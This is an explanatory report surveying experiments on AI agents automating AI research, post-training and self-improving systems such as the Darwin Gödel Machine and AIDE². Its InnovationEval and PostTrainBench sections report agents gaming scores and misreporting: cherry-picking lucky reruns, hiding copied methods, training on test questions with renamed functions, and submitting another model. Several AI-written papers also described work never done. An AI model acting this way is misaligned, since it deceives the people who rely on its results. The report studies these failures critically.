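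The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The researchers had surveyed eleven collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

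The finished papers were much worse. On the conference's scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject"). Each contained minor findings of interest. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The personality agent found, for example, that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

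### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures from the agents' logs. One was poor judgment about what makes a result convincing. For example, the personality agent picked five traits by hand and measured them largely by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words, so a high count is weak evidence that its personality has changed.

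The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the network, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, agreed that the signals it tried don't work but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". He thought the agent's fallback method copied earlier work. The fallback method scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

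The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, and ten rounds of review on the TabPFN paper all ended in "weak reject". The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a stronger experiment. David Africa, who co-wrote the human paper on personalities, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

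The agents also failed to start again after reaching a dead end. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for another approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. It could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. The rules required it to hand in a paper, which may have encouraged it to write up the failure.

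The agents managed their resources badly too. They spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work more slowly.

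Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper unread.

Some of these failures may have a common cause. The agents dropped ambitious ideas after small tests, while most of their budget for larger tests was unspent. Kirgis's co-authors disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into an early belief. The distinction matters because a scaffold that forced the agent to start afresh every day might fix the second problem, but it wouldn't supply ideas that the model can't produce.

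### How much two rejected papers prove

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, adding a loop that restarted the agent if it stopped with time and money left. This agent improved on the earlier one by finding a real dataset to work with. However, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test one properly. It made no new contribution either, so the weakness is not limited to Claude or OpenClaw.

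The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. This could easily lower a borderline paper's score by a point, but it is less likely to explain these scores, because the agents' own reviewing subagents never accepted a draft. One outside AI tool, however, recommended accepting some early drafts. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They disclosed this, released the graders' reviews, and published the detailed logs for the one paper that had since become public.

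A bigger weakness is that no person attempted the same questions within the same six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing time, and a good doctoral student might also fail to produce an acceptable paper in a week. The test shows that agents can't yet replace the original authors, but not how they compare with a person on the same deadline. However, the graders mostly objected to the choice of experiments, which more time wouldn't necessarily have improved.

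Huxiu reports that some experts blame the scaffold and think tighter constraints would solve part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold after two trial runs, with limited success. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, which was one of the faults it was supposed to correct.

A larger test used newer models on problems outside AI research. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the specialists who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the system hadn't done.

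GPT-6 Astra judged these papers and also wrote 11 of the 21 that passed the honesty check, so the ranking of the systems is doubtful. Human scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Even so, any bias towards its own papers would have made the overall result look better, not worse.

### InnovationEval

AI companies mostly need methods that make their models better, whether or not those methods would persuade academic reviewers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can find a training technique as good as a recent human-invented one that it has never seen.

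The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code, a model writes a program and receives one score for the whole attempt. A failing score doesn't show which of several hundred word fragments caused the failure, even though the computer often prints an error message that would help. SDPO works as follows:

1. The model attempts the task and fails.
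2. It receives its own attempt again, together with the error message.
3. With this hint, it calculates how likely each fragment of the attempt now seems. The mistakes usually seem less likely than before.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives similar probabilities without the hint.

The model given the error message thus acts as the teacher for the model without it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports that SDPO clearly beat GRPO, a widely used method, in scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming.

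Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each, a strong existing method as the baseline, and no internet access. The result is the share of SDPO's gain that the agent's method achieved:

(agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline).

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for instance, a method that scored 53.5 would achieve 35% of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved that share on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and part of its improvement came from steps outside the task's scope. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out those steps, the share fell to 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

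Both agents nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and picked out good results. If chance typically moves a score by one point (a standard deviation of 1), the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. In the invented example above, a method that does nothing would then appear to achieve 15% of SDPO's gain.

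The agents' notes show that both knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both agents described the new mechanisms at length in their reports and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Anyone who used such agents would have to check every result, which would take much of the time the agents are supposed to save.

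Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their logs. Their agents began with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. Apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, the two studies tested different models, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. One likely reason is that InnovationEval asked agents to raise a numerical score, which an agent can do by luck more easily than it can persuade a critical reviewer.

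Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the project and both showed signs of having had the SDPO paper in their training data. Astra got the highest score of all with a partial copy of SDPO. It didn't say where the method came from, though it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In a separate trial, they gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of the three matched the paper's result.

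These controls change what the 15% means. An agent can have the right idea and still score low because it implements the idea badly, so the score doesn't measure invention alone. The score also compares agents with a single technique that had already succeeded. Most human ideas for better training fail too, and many researchers with 3,000 hours of chip time would probably find nothing as good as SDPO. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

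### Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents

The best evidence that agents can invent methods comes from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. The agents worked on the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The experiment measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A good method lets the strong model learn from the supervisor without copying the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has closed half of the gap.

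Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. In the example, these results correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked in parallel, proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings.

The agents had 800 hours in total, ten times as many as the researchers if each researcher worked a 40-hour week. With more time, the researchers would presumably have closed more of the gap. A company may not care about the difference in hours, since it can buy another 800 agent-hours more easily than it can hire ten times as many researchers.

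Two other caveats are more serious. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic runs for its customers. A method that works only on the small models it was developed on may have exploited some peculiarity of the test. The agents' ideas may still have value, but the 97% measures success on this test, not how close anyone is to solving the supervision problem.

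### Why the results differ so much

The obvious explanation for the contrast between Anthropic's result and the shadow evaluations is that Anthropic's agents had a score. They could measure how much of the gap remained and choose which version to keep. The shadow agents had only written reviews. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' own reviews included the human graders' most damaging objections, but also many minor ones, and that the agents gave them all roughly equal weight.

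InnovationEval shows that a score isn't enough, because its agents had one and still failed. Several other differences could matter. Epoch AI's agents started from a strong method, while Anthropic's started from a weak supervisor with a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI compared its agents with a published technique, and Anthropic compared its own with a week's work by two people. The amount of compute each test needs also matters. If one training run used 30 hours of chip time, 3,000 hours would allow only 100 runs, which is few for a search in which most ideas fail.

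No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time. A good start would be to give agents the same open question twice, with and without a score. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) provides tasks that could supply the scored half of this comparison. It removes the method from each of five published AI papers but keeps the data, the tests and the older methods that the paper had beaten. Agents must invent a replacement and try to beat strong human results on the paper's own measures. But the papers are public, so newer models may already have learned the methods, as GPT-6 Astra had learned SDPO.

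### How often the solutions are new

High scores don't require new ideas. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a small model. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor starting version, an expert's solution and an automatic score from 0 to 1. Each model tried each task three times, with between two and twelve hours per run.

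The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.739. Li and colleagues then took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and had AI judges assess whether the method was new. The judges found only three that were. Most of the strong solutions adapted or combined established techniques, so Li and colleagues describe current agents more as "engineering optimizers" than as fully autonomous researchers.

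The tasks didn't require novelty, though. An agent that can score well with a known method has no reason to invent one, and a human engineer would probably use the known method too. Three in 252 is therefore better evidence of how agents usually work than of what they could do if known methods failed. AI judges may also miss an unfamiliar idea or mistake an obscure old one for a new one.

Li and colleagues also measured the steps of the work separately. All seven models reliably turned a proposed change into a correct, running program. They differed more in how quickly their chosen directions led to good solutions. Experience from earlier attempts usually helped, but it could also lead an agent to keep relying on a wrong conclusion or stay close to a mediocre solution. The TabPFN agent had the same trouble when it ruled out six approaches on its first day and never reconsidered them.

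Nobody knows how much a frontier company depends on new methods. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work may consist of improving well-defined scores. If so, agents could speed it up considerably without inventing anything. GPT-6 Astra only partly fits this description, because its pre-training researchers credited people with the central ideas.

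## Choosing training data and training another model

A laboratory can also improve a model without a new method, by training it on better data. This involves finding sources, filtering them, deciding how much of each to use, writing examples of whatever is missing, and building tasks that a program can score. Agents now do part of each step, mostly with material that people have put online.

### Finding, filtering and mixing data

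If a laboratory wants a small model to get better at chemistry, an agent can search the internet for textbooks, forum answers and ready-made datasets. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four Claude agents trained a small language model and could choose from 447 public datasets. The agents looked at 43 of them and used 27.

Filtering a large part of the web with a frontier model would cost too much, so a developer can instead have the model rate a sample of, say, 100,000 pages for how well they explain chemistry. A much smaller model then learns to predict these ratings and rates the remaining pages. The small model also learns the large one's mistakes. If the large model gives low ratings to terse laboratory notes, the filter will remove them even where they are the only record of a reaction.

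The filter must also remove from the training data any questions that will be used to test the model, or the model may memorise the answers. Researchers call this overlap contamination. Zhou and colleagues used a program that lists every run of 13 consecutive words in a test question and deletes any training example containing at least half of those runs. It removed 40,113 of about 384 million examples, but it could miss reworded questions.

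Choosing the proportions is harder. With five sources and shares in steps of 10%, there are 1,001 possible mixtures, and the only sure way to compare two of them is to train a model on each. The agents in Athanor chose proportions without much testing. All four made one collection of worked solutions the bulk of their first mixture, at 76% to 87% of the public data, and none of them compared that collection with another source under equal conditions.

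Models also write much of the missing material. In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers many questions, and a smaller one (the student) trains on the answers. The collection that the Athanor agents preferred consists of answers that its publishers had generated this way with a stronger model.

Tasks with rewards take more engineering, because each one needs a working evaluator. OpenAI's agents usually can't finish this work alone. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated one version of it in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. Their software searched for test datasets in papers from seven conferences and in an existing library of tests, and selected 547 candidates. Agents then located the data and reproduced the scoring, which yielded 315 working tasks.

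Another filter reduced these to 281, partly by dropping tasks on which a stronger and a weaker model scored within ten points of each other, since such tasks don't reliably show whether training has helped. The software adapted tests that researchers had already published, so people had decided what was worth testing.

### Learning from checked answers

If a program can check the answers, a model can produce useful training examples for itself:

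1. The model writes several answers to each problem.
2. The program discards the wrong ones.
3. The model trains on the rest.

The agents in Athanor did this with four answers per problem, keeping the shortest correct one. In the first round, one agent trained its model on 4,840 answers, and the model's average score rose from 64.0 to 65.0. Later rounds changed the score by at most 0.2.

The method works best on problems that the model sometimes solves. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, four attempts have a 76% chance of including a correct answer, but only a 4% chance if it solves the problem 1% of the time. The Athanor models rarely solved the largest logic puzzles, so they had few correct answers to learn from and stayed weak on those puzzles. A program that checks only the final answer also accepts correct answers that the model reached by bad reasoning.

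### Model collapse

A model that repeatedly trains on its own output loses variety if nothing checks that output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training each version of a small language model on text generated by the previous one. They called the result model collapse.

A much simpler model shows how it happens. Suppose adult heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 100. A computer draws *n* heights from this curve, fits a new curve to them, draws *n* heights from the new curve, and so on.

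The variance of the new curve is the average squared distance of the *n* heights from their own average. This tends to come out slightly too small, because the sample's own average fits the sample better than the true average does. If the old variance is *σ*², the sample average misses the true one by a squared distance of *σ*²/*n* on average, and the new variance falls short by that amount:

expected new variance = *σ*² − *σ*²/*n* = *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*).

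The expected variance therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/*n*) in each round. With 100 heights per round, it falls to 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its original value after 100 rounds. Most runs end lower, at around 13%, because a few runs that stay wide raise the average. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 8 centimetres, because no new measurements bring it back towards 170.

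Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 heights per round, the expected loss after 100 rounds is only 1%. Language models train on far more examples, but a rare fact appears in very few of them. A fact that makes up one in a million examples has a 37% chance of being absent from the next million, and if it is absent, a model trained only on those examples cannot recover it.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the usual demonstrations throw away the original data after each round, which no sensible developer would do. They found that models don't collapse if each round adds its output to the existing data instead of replacing it. The heights behave the same way. If the computer keeps all the heights, adds 100 new ones each round, and fits the curve to the whole collection, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original.

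Another option is to include fresh real measurements each time. If ten of every hundred heights are real, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original, and even with one in a hundred it settles at about two thirds. Shumailov and colleagues also found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original text.

These remedies work only if the developer knows which data are real, which is difficult now that the web contains so much unlabelled text by models. The real data must also be varied enough, because reusing the same ten heights in every round would preserve only those ten people's differences. If the developer keeps all the data, each round of training has more to process. Real data only prevent the loss, so a model also needs a check that separates good answers from bad ones if it is to improve by training on its own output.

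### PostTrainBench

In several benchmarks, agents must do the whole job, from finding data to delivering a trained model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and ten hours to raise its score on one test. The agent has internet access and one high-end graphics chip, but no starter code or data. It may not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations.

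In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a model called Gemma to write short programs. Claude's first training attempt used 203,178 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, at 38% complete. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and used 30,000 examples for the final attempt. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37%, and the agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

The best agent at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by their own developers. Much of the gain at this level comes from teaching a model to answer in the right format. Without training, the base models reached 18.1% when their prompts included a few solved examples.

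*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2% by November. It also describes a scaffold that scored 39.0% using the model GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7% in Claude Code. The scaffold chooses methods from a library of more than 300 papers and changes one part of the training at a time, so that the agent can tell what helped. The comparison doesn't include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest agents may already do better.

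| Test (score in %) | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Coding | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Science questions | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
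| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Agents have closed more than half of the gap at launch. Epoch AI considers the average a measure of broad skill at post-training because it covers many models and tests. But each trained model has to do well on only one test, while the developers' versions also have to handle conversation, many languages and safety. This is probably why agents beat the developers at calling functions. However, the agents had only ten hours of chip time, while the developers used thousands.

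At launch, all the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and always after fine-tuning. Agents also tended to keep the approach they started with. *TrainExplorer* reports that Claude Code switched strategy only 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the new scaffold.

Some agents cheated. A language model that checked the code and data of the runs flagged 23 cases of contamination, 12 of them in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Opus once copied test problems into its training data and changed the names of the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of the science test, ten times over. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the developer's version instead.

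Other cases look more like carelessness. GPT-5.1 Codex Max several times trained a model on a dataset whose "train" section contained the test questions. In another run, it noted that it wasn't allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate training data, then used them for this hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its working memory.

### Instructions from experienced people

Some failures come from gaps in practical knowledge. For example, agents often format conversations incorrectly, so the model learns from garbled examples. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote down what experienced engineers do and gave it to the agent as a set of procedures. To choose data, the agent first looks at what the model gets wrong and picks a source that might help. It then builds the examples and checks them for errors, duplicates and test questions before training. If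 they fail the check, the agent rebuilds them or looks for a different source.

With these procedures, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and the score of a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on a single base model, removing one set of procedures at a time. Removing the data procedures lowered the score least, from 32.6% to 29.1%, while removing the training procedures lowered it to 20.2%. People wrote all the procedures, so the gains come partly from human expertise.

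Models can also learn some of this skill through training. Gao and colleagues collected 324 successful sessions in which frontier models had post-trained other models and used them to fine-tune a much smaller model. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same set-up. This is another case of distillation, since the small model learned from the work of stronger ones.

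### Athanor

Athanor, published in October 2026, is a harder test because the agents had to produce a single model that was good at mathematics, logic, coding, general knowledge, following instructions, and carrying out household tasks in a text-based game. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 each had eight graphics chips and worked for 104 hours. They could read one another's notes and use one another's models, but they couldn't use an outside model as a teacher.

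The agents could see their scores on one set of tests. Zhou and colleagues kept a second set sealed, with different questions on the same six abilities, and didn't tell the agents it existed. A model that had merely fitted the visible tests would do badly on the sealed ones.

| | Visible tests | Sealed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3-4B) | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Developer's standard version | 66.5 | 47.9 |
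| Developer's reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents thus matched the developer's standard version, from July 2025, for about $12,000 in chip time and use of Claude. The sealed tests make this much stronger evidence than a PostTrainBench score, although it comes from a single trial. The match also depends on the household game, since the agents had trained their model on recorded play of it. Without the game, their model would average 42.9 on the sealed tests and the developer's would average 44.1. The agents' model was clearly worse at logic (62.5 against 77.7) and mathematics (33.3 against 42.5).

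One agent's fix for repetitive output shows the extent of the agents' engineering skills. On most of the visible tests, the model always had to pick the most likely next word, and it often got stuck repeating itself. Reinforcement learning didn't help, because the model wrote its practice answers with some randomness and rarely got stuck. The agent removed the randomness from a quarter of the practice answers so that training could penalise the repetition. Together with a new set of practice problems, this raised the average score from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents soon copied the change.

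The agents' judgement about data was less reliable. They noticed wrong formats and overlong answers but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One agent wrote that some reference answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. Another wrote a program that produced 6,900 step-by-step solutions to logic puzzles. Training on these solutions lowered the model's logic score from about 49 to 27, and the agent dropped the solutions after reading the results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a related weakness in that they relied on small handmade or synthetic datasets.

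The agents reached a score of 60 on the visible tests within a day and gained only about seven more points in the next three. In the last two days, no step that led to the final model brought in new training data. The agents combined the models they already had and trained them on their own checked answers.

Zhou and colleagues found that earlier versions of Athanor, which prescribed more of the procedure, held stronger agents back. This finding seems to conflict with AutoTrainess, but AutoTrainess used weaker models, which probably need more guidance. People still contributed a lot to Athanor by building the tests, cleaning the data pool and writing starter code that raised the visible score to 36.4 without any research.

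All the models trained in these tests were tiny by current standards, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and were already pre-trained by someone else. Trial runs on a frontier model would cost far more because it has far more weights. Kirgis and colleagues note OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller commercial model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. However, the 81-page document that OpenAI published about Sol's abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

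### Data that only people can provide

Agents in these tests used data that was already online, but a lot of useful knowledge is not online. A chemical company, for example, may have forty years of failed experiments recorded in paper notebooks. To train on them, an AI lab has to persuade the company to share them, agree on a price, and settle whether competitors could extract trade secrets from the finished model. An agent could draft the contract, but people would have to sign it and scan the notebooks.

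Laboratories also pay experts to write tasks. A chemist might write a problem about an unexpected by-product, along with the solution and a marking scheme. A model can write such problems too, but it can't supply reliable answers to those it can't reliably solve. Expert tasks are therefore most valuable when they are just beyond the model's ability.

People also decide what a model should not learn. Once someone has written a rule, a model can apply it to billions of pages, but choosing the rule involves a trade-off. A paper on how a nerve agent attacks the body could help a poisoner or a doctor looking for an antidote, so removing it makes the model safer but less useful. The agents in Athanor had no reason to consider this trade-off, because their only goal was to maximise the score, and none of the six tests would have lowered a model's score for knowing how to make a poison.

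## Systems that change their own code or weights

In the training experiments, Claude improved Gemma's programming score without changing its own weights. To improve itself, a system has to change its own code or weights. According to an old objection, self-improvement can't get far because a machine has to contain a plan of whatever it makes, and so can only make things simpler than itself.

### Von Neumann's automaton

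The mathematician John von Neumann discussed this objection in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. Ordinary machines seem to support it, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. A machine that copies itself also seems to need a plan that includes a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

Von Neumann designed an imaginary machine on a grid of cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. The machine has three main parts:

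- *A*, the constructor, reads a description and builds the machine it describes.
- *B*, the copier, copies any description without interpreting it.
- *C*, the controller, runs *A*, then *B*, and gives the copied description to the new machine.

*d*(*X*) denotes the description of a machine *X*. If *A*+*B*+*C* carries *d*(*A*+*B*+*C*), it builds another *A*+*B*+*C* and gives it a copy of the description, so the new machine can reproduce too. The description doesn't need to contain itself, because *B* copies it as a plain string of symbols.

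If the same machine receives the description *d*(*A*+*B*+*C*+*D*), where *D* is any additional machine, it builds an offspring that includes *D*, which the parent lacks. The offspring can pass *D* on. The parent has therefore built something more complicated than itself.

This removes the logical objection but doesn't explain where a good *D* comes from. Von Neumann relied on mutations, which are random errors in the description, and most of these wreck the machine. Copying is also very slow. The first complete simulation, in 1995, used a slightly modified version of the design, with 6,329 cells for the machine and 145,315 for its description, and needed 63 billion steps to make one copy.

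### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would choose its changes by mathematical proof. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with a program for its ordinary work, a measure of success called utility, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its surroundings. A second program searches for a rewrite together with a proof that

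expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of searching further.

The machine compares making a rewrite now with continuing to search, which might turn up better rewrites later, so it won't accept a small gain that rules out a larger one. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the program that searches for proofs.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, call such proofs generally impractical. One problem is the size of the search. If a proof has 40 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^40 candidates, and a computer that checked a trillion a second would need about 3 × 10^20 years to check them all. A good search skips most of the candidates, but it still needs axioms to reason from. To prove that a new kind of memory will help an agent fix more bugs, the machine would need axioms for how its language model behaves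 and which bugs people will bring to it, and nobody can write those axioms down.

Under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine might also miss some useful rewrites because it cannot prove they are useful.

Working systems test each change to themselves instead of proving that it is an improvement, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts. This makes self-modification practical, but a change can pass a test by luck.

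### Two questions to ask of a working system

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and criticize the field for using the same terms for very different ambitions. "Self-improvement" can refer to a model correcting its own essay or to a model retraining itself.

Huxiu proposes two conditions that help distinguish self-improvement from other gains in performance. First, the next round must inherit the change. A model that thinks for longer may give a better answer, but the model itself is unchanged for the next task. Second, the changed system must be able to keep improving itself, and ideally get better at doing so. An agent might learn to fix more bugs without getting any better at redesigning agents.

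### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The scaffold is the easiest part of an agent to change, because it is ordinary code. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), from a team that included Jeff Clune, runs the usual loop of proposals and tests on coding agents. The difference is that the programs in its archive also write the proposals:

1. Put one simple coding agent in the archive and score it.
2. Pick a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance.
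3. Have a language model read the record of a task that the parent failed and suggest a new feature.
4. Have the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code.
5. Test the new agent on coding tasks.
6. Keep it in the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Otherwise discard it.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents added features such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that makes several attempts at a repair and picks the best.

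Each new agent starts from its parent's code, so it inherits these changes. The team assumed that agents would also get better at making changes, since editing an agent is itself a coding task. To check this, they ran a version in which the starting agent made every change. That version reached about 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system. This suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents, although the 11-point gap is not decisive because search results vary by chance.

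However, an agent that codes well does not always produce offspring that code well. Suppose one agent scores 50% and its offspring average 45%, while another scores 45% and its offspring average 55%. A search based only on each agent's own score would select the first. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants.

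Huxiu gives results from a November 2026 paper that ran both systems on a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%. A third system, ELITE, raised its starting agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% without testing any candidates on tasks. It compares the candidates' code and merges compatible features, which made it 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The small differences in score suggest that the choice of parents matters less on this test than one might expect.

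People set how the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive worked and how its search picked parents, and its agents could not change either. The language model's weights stayed the same. A later system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure that makes the changes too. The tests also stayed fixed. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish.

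### AIDE²

AIDE², built by Weco AI, applies the idea to agents that do AI research. In its inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold. The research agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the outer loop evaluates it on a second set that it can't see. Every version of the research agent gets the same budget, so none can score higher just by using more resources.

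In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by Weco's own product, which people had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent matched or beat Weco's product on four outside benchmarks, although an earlier version beat the final one on two of them.

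The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, and its prompts included the full history of its attempts. The final agent switches between five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. It also reads only a short summary of earlier attempts, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. Some of the additions do nothing. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the agents' runs and found that one addition, a rule against picking lucky scores, had never changed a choice.

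Each accepted rewrite in AIDE² became the starting point for the next, so later versions inherited earlier improvements. In the main run, Weco's human-built product, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 proposals. The research agents it was rewriting ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The improved agent did not take over the next round of research in that run, although Huxiu writes that it does. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which shows no acceleration. There was no reason to expect any while the same agent did the rewriting.

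Srikanth and colleagues tested the second question separately, in what they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first 50 steps ran the outer loop in three new runs, and Weco's product ran it in three other runs. The average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the product. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the product, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

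A rule of thumb from statistics shows how far three runs are from enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups, each group needs about

16*σ*²/*δ*² runs,

where *σ* is the typical spread between runs. With three runs per group, the difference would have to be about 2.3 times the spread. Detecting a difference equal to the spread takes 16 runs per group. At the speed of the main run, 32 runs of 50 steps would take about 130 days if they ran one after another, and the running costs would rise in proportion.

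### Writing training data and training recipes

Improving a scaffold doesn't change the language model inside it. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), changes a model's weights by training the model on data it wrote itself. In one experiment, the model read a short passage, wrote statements that followed from it, and trained on them. It then had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

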